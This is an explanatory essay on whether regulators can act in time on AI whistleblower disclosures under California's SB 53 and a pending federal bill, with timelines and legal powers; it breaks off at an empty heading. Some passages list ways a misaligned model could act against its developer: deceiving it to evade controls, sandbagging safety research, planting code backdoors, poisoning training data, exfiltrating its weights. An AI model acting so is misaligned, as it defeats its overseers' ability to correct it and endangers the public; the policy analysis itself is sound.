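# Whether Regulators Can Act on AI Safety Disclosures Before Harm Occurs

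## What a protected disclosure is and what must happen after it

A protected disclosure is a report of danger or lawbreaking for which the law forbids an employer to punish the employee who made it. Employees in finance and in the US federal government have had such protection for decades. Employees of AI companies had little of it until 29 September 2025, when California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Since 1 January 2026, the law has protected some employees of the companies that train the most powerful AI models when they warn the authorities of a possible catastrophe. The hope is that an insider will see a danger early and tell an official, who will act before anyone gets hurt. Whether the official can act in time depends on matters that SB 53 mostly does not address, above all expertise, legal powers and the speed of AI development.

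An AI model of this kind is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI had publicly crossed the computing threshold by 26 January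 2026, and only OpenAI had also crossed the revenue threshold. Larger training runs since then have very likely added companies to both groups.

Companies often use a new model internally for programming, research and testing before they release it, and they may never release it. This is called internal deployment, although SB 53 calls it "internal use" and applies "deploy" only to release to outsiders. A company can release a model by offering it over the internet while keeping the weights on its own computers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The difference matters to regulators because a company can switch off an internet service, but nobody can recall weights once outsiders have copies. Publication or theft of the weights is therefore an irreversible step, meaning that no later order can undo it.

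### What whistleblower law does

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, but many stay quiet because they fear for their jobs. More of them will speak if employers are forbidden to punish them for it. The paper adds that the people who helped build a model are often the only ones able to recognise its risks.

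In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad promises never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused with nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, and the law offered Kokotajlo little help. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

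A law that answers this complaint still regulates only employment. It prohibits the employer from dismissing, demoting or threatening the person who reported. Bullock and Arnold consider it a merit of the pending federal bill that it would put no affirmative duty on AI companies. The bill would not put one on the government either. An official can read a protected disclosure and take no action on it without breaking any whistleblower law.

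### Who may report what under SB 53

The law gives the fullest protection to covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Nobody yet knows how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that theft of a model's weights can count as a critical safety incident for this purpose even if it causes only property loss, so a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or part of it. Late amendments narrowed the eligible group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

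A covered employee may report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must be "specific and substantial", must threaten public health or safety, and must result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only some incidents qualify:

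- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee may also report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. An older section of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to a government agency, so employees outside the covered group may report violations too. Neither protection extends to contractors,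 whom AI companies often hire for safety testing.

A hypothetical that Bullock and Arnold wrote before SB 53 passed shows how much depends on these definitions. A routine test reveals that a user who tricks a company's new model past its safeguards can get it to plan and execute cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. Under SB 53, an employee would struggle to report the danger itself. The damage would fall far short of a billion dollars, and a human would be directing the attacks, which takes them outside the listed incidents (unless the model's help extended to, say, a chemical weapon). It would be safer for the employee to report the false statement, provided it concerned catastrophic risk or the company's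 framework.

SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over that employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not expressly protect a report to the press, even when danger is imminent. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who reported every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter.

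The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a danger or a violation. An employee who had good grounds but turns out to be wrong keeps the protection. For dangers, though, the standard is harder to meet than it seems, because the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the risk exceeds the 50-person or billion-dollar threshold. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this will deter employees from reporting, since hardly anyone can quantify the harm a novel system might cause.

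If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge can grant one before deciding the case. The injunction protects the employee against retaliation but does not restrict what the company does with the model.

SB 53 does not require anyone to investigate an employee's report or act on it. The Attorney General "may transmit" a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly anonymised summary of such reports. Under older law, the Attorney General refers calls to the state's whistleblower hotline to an appropriate authority for review and possible investigation.

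California's Office of Emergency Services does have to review the reports of critical safety incidents that developers must file, normally within 15 days of discovery. But most of those reports will come after the harm. For developers' reports, a critical safety incident means one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
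- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception case can arise before anyone has suffered harm. Large developers also send the office periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. Early warning still falls largely to employees because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, SB 53 does not otherwise require a company to tell the office about a catastrophic danger it has found.

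### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader measure, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792; the House version is H.R. 3460), on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House passed its own version of the defense bill on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described both the Act and the amendment as proposals. The Act was still pending at the last report, on 18 September, when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said that the Senate version of the defense bill had failed to reach the floor and that the two chambers were about to negotiate.

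The bill would cover contractors and former employees as well as current ones, and it would protect reports to members of Congress. It would protect reports of a *failure to appropriately respond* to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that under this wording an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. The only legal violations the bill covers are federal, so it would not protect someone merely for reporting a breach of SB 53.

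Like SB 53, the Act does not require anyone to act on what an employee reports. A coalition of whistleblower groups wrote in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that the Act "only fulfils its potential if we have meaningful AI laws". A report cannot lead to action unless the company has broken a rule or an official has the power to intervene.

### From a report to a lower risk

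Eight things have to happen for a disclosure to reduce a risk when the company is unwilling to act. An insider learns of the danger and reports it. The authority picks the report out from the others, investigates, finds a legal basis for acting, and issues an order or obtains one from a court. The company complies, and this reduces the danger.

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer's published framework commits it to testing whether each new model can give expert-level help with biological weapons, both before wide internal use and again before release. A safety tester learns from the logs that nobody has run the test on a model due for release in three weeks. The tester also finds that the draft report on the model lists the test as passed. Hundreds of staff already use the model every day.

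The tester learned this only because the safety team had access to the logs. The tester can frame the report around a violation, for which the evidence is good, because the company has not complied with its own framework. The skipped test is weak evidence of danger, since it shows only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. If the framework had required the test only before release, the company could still have run it in time, and there would have been no violation to report until release day, too late for a warning to be useful. The tester could use the internal channel, but goes to the Attorney General because the first monthly update might not be due until after the release.

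Whoever receives the report has to recognize that it comes with a deadline and know what the missing test is for. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI urges both the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to secure specialist expertise. Investigators then need the logs, the framework and the company's account, since another team may have run an equivalent test under a different name. The tester needed only reasonable cause to be protected, but an order against the company will require more than that.

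If the investigators confirm the story, SB 53 gives the Attorney General a basis for seeking a civil penalty. Blocking the release would require stop power, the legal authority to order a company to halt, restrict or reverse a model's training, internal use or release. It is doubtful that anyone in California clearly has that authority. If a court does grant an injunction, the company may postpone the release but keep using the model internally, so part of the danger would remain. Even full compliance achieves little unless the test is good enough to find the problem and someone then fixes it. The order would also come too late if a thief had copied the weights in the second week.

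The response time, from when the authority receives a report to when its action changes what the company does, must be under 21 days in this case. Taking a week to sort the report and two weeks to investigate it would leave no time for the court. The process can also fail at any step. If each of the eight steps independently had a 90 percent chance of success, all eight would succeed about 43 percent of the time.

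That figure is only an illustration, and it may be too pessimistic. The steps are not independent, since an authority with clear powers would probably also hire the staff to use them. A company can also act before all the steps are complete. A manager who hears from the tester can order the test the same day, and a company that learns of an inquiry may delay the release on its lawyers' advice.

### Stopping a harm, preventing the next one, and punishment

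People may mean different things when they say a disclosure "worked." In the tester's case, the Attorney General might get the release postponed until the company has run the test and dealt with what it found, which would stop the harm the tester reported. Or the company might release the model on schedule and agree six months later to have outsiders check the tests on all its future models. That could prevent a repetition, but the public would meanwhile have been exposed to whatever the untested model could do. Or the Attorney General might win a penalty two years later, which would hold the company accountable. One report can lead to all of these, but only stopping the reported harm has to happen before the release.

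The distinction matters when advocates cite the record of whistleblowing in other fields. Bullock and Arnold note that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since its programme began. Because the awards follow successful enforcement cases, they are strong evidence that insiders have information regulators want, but they only weakly indicate how much harm anyone stopped in time.

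Punishment can prevent later harm if companies fear it enough to change their behavior. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, about the smallest that counts as large.

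## How much time AI development leaves for a response

For a disclosure to stop the harm it describes, five delays must fit into the time that is left. The employee takes a while to report. The authority needs time to sort the report from the others, to investigate it, and to issue an order or obtain one from a court. The company then needs time to comply. The timing condition is that these delays add up to less than the time between the insider's discovery of the danger and the irreversible step:

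*reporting + sorting + investigating + ordering + complying < time from discovery to irreversible step*

The response time includes everything on the left except the employee's own delay, which can be long. The safety tester in the earlier example had 21 days until the release. If the tester spends six of them looking for a lawyer, the authority has 15 days left.

As an illustration, if an employee takes one week to report, the authority takes one week to sort the report and three to investigate, a court takes two weeks to grant an injunction, and the company takes three days to comply, the whole process takes 52 days. That would be quick for a contested legal case.

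When the irreversible step has a planned date, as the publication of a model's weights does, one can check whether a response would come in time by comparing how long it would take with the time left before that date. Thefts and accidents have no planned date, so one can only estimate how likely the harm is to come before the response.

### When nobody knows the date

Suppose that a harmful event arrives at a constant rate r per month. In a very short stretch of time dt, the chance of the event is r·dt and the chance of escaping it is 1 − r·dt. Multiplying the chances of escape over all the short stretches in T months gives e^(−rT). The chance that harm comes before a response that takes T months is therefore

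1 − e^(−rT)

The rates below are made up, since nobody has measured r for any catastrophic danger from AI.

| Rate per month | Harm within a year if nobody responds | Harm before a four-month response | Harm before a one-week response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | over 99% | 86% | 11% |

At the lower rate, if an order issued after four months removes the danger completely, it cuts the year's risk from 45 to 18 percent, about 60 percent of the reduction an instant response would achieve. At the higher rate, the same order achieves only about 13 percent of what an instant response would. The value of a regulator that needs four months therefore depends heavily on how imminent the danger is, and the insider may be the only person with an informed view on that.

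The formula depends only on the product of r and T, so if a danger will arrive in half the time, the authority has to work twice as fast to keep the same odds.

When harm accumulates, a late order can still prevent much of it. If a model would leak private data at a steady pace for a year, an order after four months prevents two thirds of the leak. Much the same is true of harms that can recur, such as a model's help with cyberattacks. At a rate of 0.05 attacks per month, the expected number in a year is 0.6, and an order after four months prevents 0.4 of them on average, even if the first has already taken place.

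Theft of the weights is different because it needs to happen only once. If a thief copies them in month three, an order in month four cannot recover them. With r at 0.05, there is an 82 percent chance that the theft has not happened yet, in which case the order is very useful. Otherwise it is useless, and the authority may not know which case it is in.

The constant rate is a simplification. The danger from a model probably jumps when the company puts it into wide internal use and again at release, when many more people can misuse it. The time a regulator has to act therefore depends on how quickly companies reach those points.

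### Release dates and testing windows

Claude Mythos is the AI company Anthropic's most capable line of models. Claude Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, for general use. A system card is the technical and safety report that accompanies a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. The table lists these dates with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

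| Developer | From one model to the next | Dates | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 7 August to 12 November 2025 | 97 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, by way of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 12 November 2025 to 23 April 2026 | 162 days, or about 40 per model |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 7 April to 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 9 June to 1 September 2026 | 84 days |
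| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 | 1 September to 9 November 2026 | 69 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | November 2025 to February 2026 | about 3 months |

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model changed, and GPT-5.3-Codex was mainly a programming model. An investigation that takes longer than the time between releases ends with findings about a model the company has already replaced. The company can then say it has fixed the problem, and investigators have to start again to find out whether that is true. An authority could still restrict the older model long after its successor has come out.

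Outside testers have had much less time than these intervals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days (METR 2026). In that time it ran a few tests of the model's skill at AI research. It based its overall view mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Ten days would be very short for a state investigator starting from nothing.

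The window was longer for the next model, Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. The summary that METR (2026) published at its release contains observations from 23 September, 47 days before the release and only 22 days after Mythos 5.1 came out. By then METR had already judged an early version of Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. An employee worried about the model in late September would have had almost seven weeks to get someone to act before the release, but the 52-day response would still have come five days after it.

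### Internal deployment

A model can do damage before its release because the developer's staff are already using it. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview, the first model of the line, available for internal use on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card. The company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave access to selected organisations rather than the public. If an employee had discovered a danger on the first day of internal use, the 52-day response would have ended ten days after the announcement.

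According to the Institute for Security and Technology think tank's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let Mythos Preview work broadly inside the company as an agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The reviewers looked for signs that the model would act against its developer's intentions. The most concerning behavior emerged only later, during monitored internal use, partly because long tasks on networked computers are hard to imitate in a test. The time an employee has to raise a concern may therefore start only after the company has taken the first risky step.

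IST adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved. That should reassure the public more than people worried about internal use, since the staff's own systems were exposed to the worse versions.

Outsiders have few ways to see what happens while a model is in internal use. The model has no customers who might notice odd behavior, no release page, and often no system card that other researchers could check. The public learned of Mythos on 26 March, 30 days after internal use began, and only because draft blog posts had leaked. Anthropic reportedly warned government officials about the model's abilities that month, but did so voluntarily.

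California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use are too infrequent to fill the gap, since Mythos Preview went from first internal use to announcement in less than half a quarter. Anthropic's policy at the time suggested that the company had to publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of some internal deployments. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, argues that the company probably broke the policy by giving a few outside customers early access without publishing anything, and that it is unclear whether the 30-day rule for internal use applied. Anthropic published its analysis on 7 April, the day of the announcement. Even if it had published at the 30-day deadline, outsiders would have had the analysis only 12 days before the announcement.

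Some models may never be released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. A rule that applies only at release would never cover such a model. Until the next quarterly summary, California would rely on the company or an employee to volunteer information about it.

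### Faster research inside the companies

Internal deployment is especially awkward for regulators because companies use their newest models to build the next ones. If that speeds up research, AI will advance further in a delay of the same length than it used to.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to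 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

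Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Still, the evaluators saw the redacted material and stood by their conclusion, which is better evidence than outsiders usually get about a company's internal research.

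The gaps between Mythos models were 63, 84 and 69 days, which show no clear trend, so release intervals have not obviously halved. The acceleration presumably appears as larger improvements from one model to the next, with releases about as frequent as before. A regulator's knowledge therefore goes out of date sooner. If the pace of progress has doubled, a four-month response now spans as much progress as eight months did before. If the pace has risen by the estimated factor of 1.4, the equivalent is about five and a half months. A company's safeguards, and the tests a report relies on, would have to stay adequate through that additional progress.

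METR's own work shows how easily an investigation can fall behind. Its assessment took 78 days on site, longer than the 69 days between the releases of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, even though the company cooperated and the investigators were specialists. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during the assessment and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published that correction 113 days after 15 July.

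The comparison is somewhat unfair to regulators. METR was answering a broad and difficult question, and nobody had asked it for an emergency ruling. Investigators should be able to find out within days whether a company ran a particular test, if they can get the logs. Investigating a report that a model has begun to undermine its developer's research would be much more like METR's task.

Anthropic's assessment of how much AI was accelerating its research also changed quickly. On 1 September, it judged Mythos 5.1's effect on the speed of internal research to be in line with current trends. In early November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An official relying on the September assessment would have had outdated information within ten weeks.

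Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the change inside the company must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument starts from the fact that a model's abilities depend on computing power and on methods that make better use of it. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power grows no faster than before, progress in methods has to become three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra estimates that progress in methods is roughly two to three times as fast as before.

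Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so speeding it up by two to three times takes four to nine times as much effective labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The staff informally report a figure of about twelve times.

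If that is right, a three-week investigation would span about 30 weeks of research labour at the old speed, but only about six weeks of progress. The estimate could easily be wrong. It is subject to all the uncertainty in METR's estimate, it assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra also warns that the acceleration could compound, because better models would speed up the work on their successors. A simple extrapolation would then reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Even without compounding, faster research would be a problem for a legal process of fixed length, because AI would advance further before the process ended.

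Authorities could use AI too, and it would probably help them sort reports and read logs much faster. It would speed up the other steps less, because a company will still want time to answer an accusation and a judge will still want to hear both sides.

### What an order can still undo

The irreversible step comes at different points for different dangers, and some stages leave much more room for a late order.

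A **training run** is the easiest to stop. Developers save copies of the weights as they go, so they can pause a run and resume it later, though they lose time and their computers sit idle. They can also delete the result. An order at this stage prevents every kind of later harm, provided nobody has stolen a copy and the model has not been able to act on outside systems during training. But the evidence is weakest at this stage because nobody has yet seen what the finished model can do.

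**Internal deployment** is easy to end and harder to undo. The company can switch the model off in minutes, but the code it wrote and the data it prepared remain in use. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists several ways in which a model with bad aims could cause lasting harm from inside the company:

- doing deliberately poor work on safety research, or undermining particular projects;
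- hiding back doors in code for the benefit of later models;
- poisoning the data on which the company will train those models;
- copying its own weights out of the company and running on its own;
- continuing to run inside the company without permission.

The company can repair most of these if it finds them, but it cannot undo the escape of the weights. To repair the others, it would have to check everything the model had touched, and each week of delay would give it more to check. If the next model has already trained on poisoned data, the company may have to discard that model as well.

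A company can quickly withdraw a **hosted release**, which customers use over the internet. In June 2026, after a letter from the US government, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg News reported that unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, but because the model was hosted, Anthropic could cut off their access.

Withdrawing a model does not erase what users have already learned from it. The first 50 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by May, and the security researcher Patrick Garrity reported in September that less than 1 percent of the flaws the model had discovered were fixed. Those organisations were looking for flaws to repair, but criminals with the same list could have gone on using it long after the company had withdrawn the model. Competitors can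 also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, and no order to the original developer would remove what those models had learned.

If a company plans to **publish a model's weights**, a regulator has to issue any order before publication. The company and many of its employees know the date in advance, so a planned publication is one of the better cases for early disclosure, if the insider reports when the company sets the date rather than in the final week.

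**Stolen weights** are a harder case, because regulators can't predict when a theft will happen and the company may not notice it for months. Police might seize the thief's computers, but could rarely be sure that no other copy existed. To be useful, a disclosure needs to report weak security before anyone exploits it. After a theft, officials can only make the weights less useful, for instance by getting software companies to fix the flaws that the model could exploit.

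**An agent acting on outside systems** leaves the least time for a response. It can delete files, send messages or break into a computer within minutes. Victims may be able to restore deleted files from backups, but they cannot undo the leak of a password or private document. No authority can receive a report, investigate it and obtain an order that quickly. Only the agent's developer or operator can stop it in time, using monitoring and controls that are already in place. In August 2026 Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that its models would act harmfully against its intentions. Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

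### Dangers that build slowly

Regulators may have a better chance of acting in time than these timings suggest, because much of what an insider could report is an ongoing practice. A company that monitors its agents badly in March will probably still do so in July. Poor security around the model weights and a habit of skipping tests when a release is near are also likely to persist. An authority that acts too late for one model may still be in time for later ones.

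When a danger is slow, it matters far more that the authority responds at all than that it responds within a week. Suppose weak security gives thieves a 1 percent chance per month of copying a model's weights. Over three years, the chance of a theft is about 30 percent. If the authority takes four months to respond, the chance of a theft before then is about 4 percent, so the response removes nearly nine tenths of the risk.

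METR's late correction is a small example. By the time METR published its review of the July models, Anthropic had released a newer one. But the question of how the company judges whether AI is speeding up its research still applied after that release, so the answer was useful in November.

One weakness of this reply is that a practice can last for years and then cause harm in a single sudden event. Weak security, for example, does no visible harm until a theft, and the years without an incident make it harder to persuade a busy official that the matter is urgent. There is a long time to fix the practice, but no long warning of the harm itself.

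The danger from an unchanged practice also grows as models improve. Poor monitoring, a minor fault when a model can barely finish an hour's work, becomes a serious one when the model can break into computers. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of harm starts at 1 percent per month and doubles every four months. The chance that harm occurs during a four-month response is about 6 percent if the response begins now, and about 21 percent if it begins eight months later and no harm has occurred by then.

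So a slow authority can do a good deal about bad practices if employees report them early. An employee who waits for proof that a practice is dangerous will probably get it from a more capable model, when each month of delay is riskier. SB 53 encourages employees to wait, because anyone who reports a danger rather than a violation has to meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk, which is hard to do before the practice causes visible harm.

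## What United States authorities can order under existing law

No general US law requires an AI company to get permission before it trains, uses or releases a model. Officials who want to intervene must rely mostly on powers created for other purposes, such as consumer protection and export control. The table shows whether each authority can demand information, enter a company or test its models, order a halt, and act before harm occurs.

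| Authority | Demand information | Enter or test | Order a halt | Act before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives set reports | No | No | Rarely |
| California Attorney General | Yes | No | Through a court | Yes, against planned lawbreaking |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes | No | Through a court, for repeated lawbreaking | Rarely |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes | No | Through a court | Yes, against imminent unfair or deceptive conduct |
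| Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes | No | Share sales, not models | Only to protect investors |
| Commerce Department's testing centre | By agreement | By agreement | No | By advice only |
| Commerce Department's export controls | Yes | No general power to test | Yes, without a court, on disputed legal grounds | Yes |

### Incident reports in California

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, mainly coordinates the state's response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. A report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 does not let the office demand the underlying logs, send inspectors or test the model.

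The usual 15-day deadline for reporting an incident drops to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as a police department. The emergency office may therefore not hear about the most urgent cases for up to 15 days. Critical safety incidents mostly involve harm that has already happened, so the 24-hour rule mainly helps limit further harm.

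Members of the public can also submit incident reports, but the office may ignore them. The office can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's if it is at least about as strict. A developer that chose the federal standard might then send California no incident reports.

### Turning a violation into a court order

Under California's Government Code, the Attorney General can subpoena documents and testimony before suing anyone, but must go to court to enforce the subpoena if a company refuses to comply. SB 53 adds penalties for developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident, or fail to follow their own framework. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under SB 53.

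A company can also change a commitment before breaking it. SB 53 lets a large developer modify its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the company in the earlier example had removed the biological weapons test from its framework before skipping it, the safety tester could have reported the danger but not a violation.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the California Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. SB 53 is weak even against violations, because its only provision on injunctions protects employees from retaliation. Two older bodies of California law might provide some of the missing authority.

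The more useful statute is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A business practice that violates almost any other law counts as unlawful, so the Attorney General can use this statute to enforce laws that don't themselves provide for injunctions. Section 17203 lets a court restrain anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in such conduct, so the state can seek an injunction before a violation or any harm occurs.

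In the tester's case, the company has already broken its framework by putting the model into wide internal use without the test. It also proposes to publish a report that falsely lists the test as passed. The Attorney General could ask a court to forbid the release until the company has followed its framework and corrected the report. Because such an order would address the violation rather than any danger from the model, the company could still release the model after running the test and finding something alarming, provided it described the finding truthfully and had made no commitment about what it would do next.

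The company would probably object that the Legislature chose a penalty for these violations and deliberately left out injunctions, since the same act lets employees seek them. The Attorney General has a good answer, because under Section 5 of SB 53 the act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the Unfair Competition Law predates SB 53. The clause that reserves lawsuits to the Attorney General covers only the civil penalty. On this reading, the San Francisco City Attorney, who can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, could seek an injunction even against a developer too small for SB 53's penalties.

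Without a violation, the state could still argue that releasing a dangerous model is "unfair". California courts have disagreed about what that word means in consumer cases, so an official could not count on winning quickly.

Public authorities can also ask a court to end a public nuisance, even if no one has violated a specific statute. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property, and that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. A model that repeatedly broke into hospitals' computers might qualify, and an order could prevent the next attack. An order against a model that had not yet hurt anyone would be much harder to obtain, because courts are reluctant to restrain a lawful business over a harm that might never happen. Nuisance cases can also take many years.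 Local governments in California sued paint makers over lead paint in 2000 and settled in 2019.

The Institute's finding therefore holds up fairly well. The Attorney General has a plausible way to stop a release if a company has broken a rule or is about to. The legal theories available for stopping a model that is dangerous but breaks no rule are uncertain, and they are weakest before harm occurs.

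### What a judge needs, and how soon

In an emergency, a California judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so. The state must show that great or irreparable injury would occur before the court could hold a normal hearing. If the judge grants the order without notifying the company, the court must normally hold a hearing on a longer-lasting preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 if there is good cause.

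At that hearing the judge considers how likely the state is to win at trial and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The California Supreme Court made preliminary injunctions easier for public authorities to obtain in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). When a law specifically provides for injunctions and the authority shows a reasonable probability of winning, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then weigh the actual harms to both sides.

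The tester's evidence supports the first part of this test much better than the second. The framework, the logs and the draft report could prove the violation. But the company might show that postponing the release would cost it a great deal, and the state would then have to explain how dangerous the model was, which nobody would know because the safety test had not been run.

The lawsuit against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft shows how long a contested case can take, even with a cooperative judge. The Attorney General and three cities sued on 5 May 2020, partly under the Unfair Competition Law, over the companies' treatment of drivers as contractors. The judge granted a preliminary injunction on 10 August, 97 days later. That is longer than any recent gap between Mythos models. The state did not ask for the injunction until late June, so a more urgent case could have moved faster.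 The companies appealed, and the injunction never took effect because voters approved a measure in November that exempted them.

California's rules on appeals also put the state in a better position before a model is released than after. An appeal generally suspends an order to do something but not an order to refrain from doing it. An order forbidding a release could therefore remain in force during an appeal, while an order to run a test or withdraw a model might be suspended as soon as the company appealed. SB 53 prevents an appeal from suspending an injunction that protects an employee, but it has no such rule for orders about models.

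### California's agreement with OpenAI

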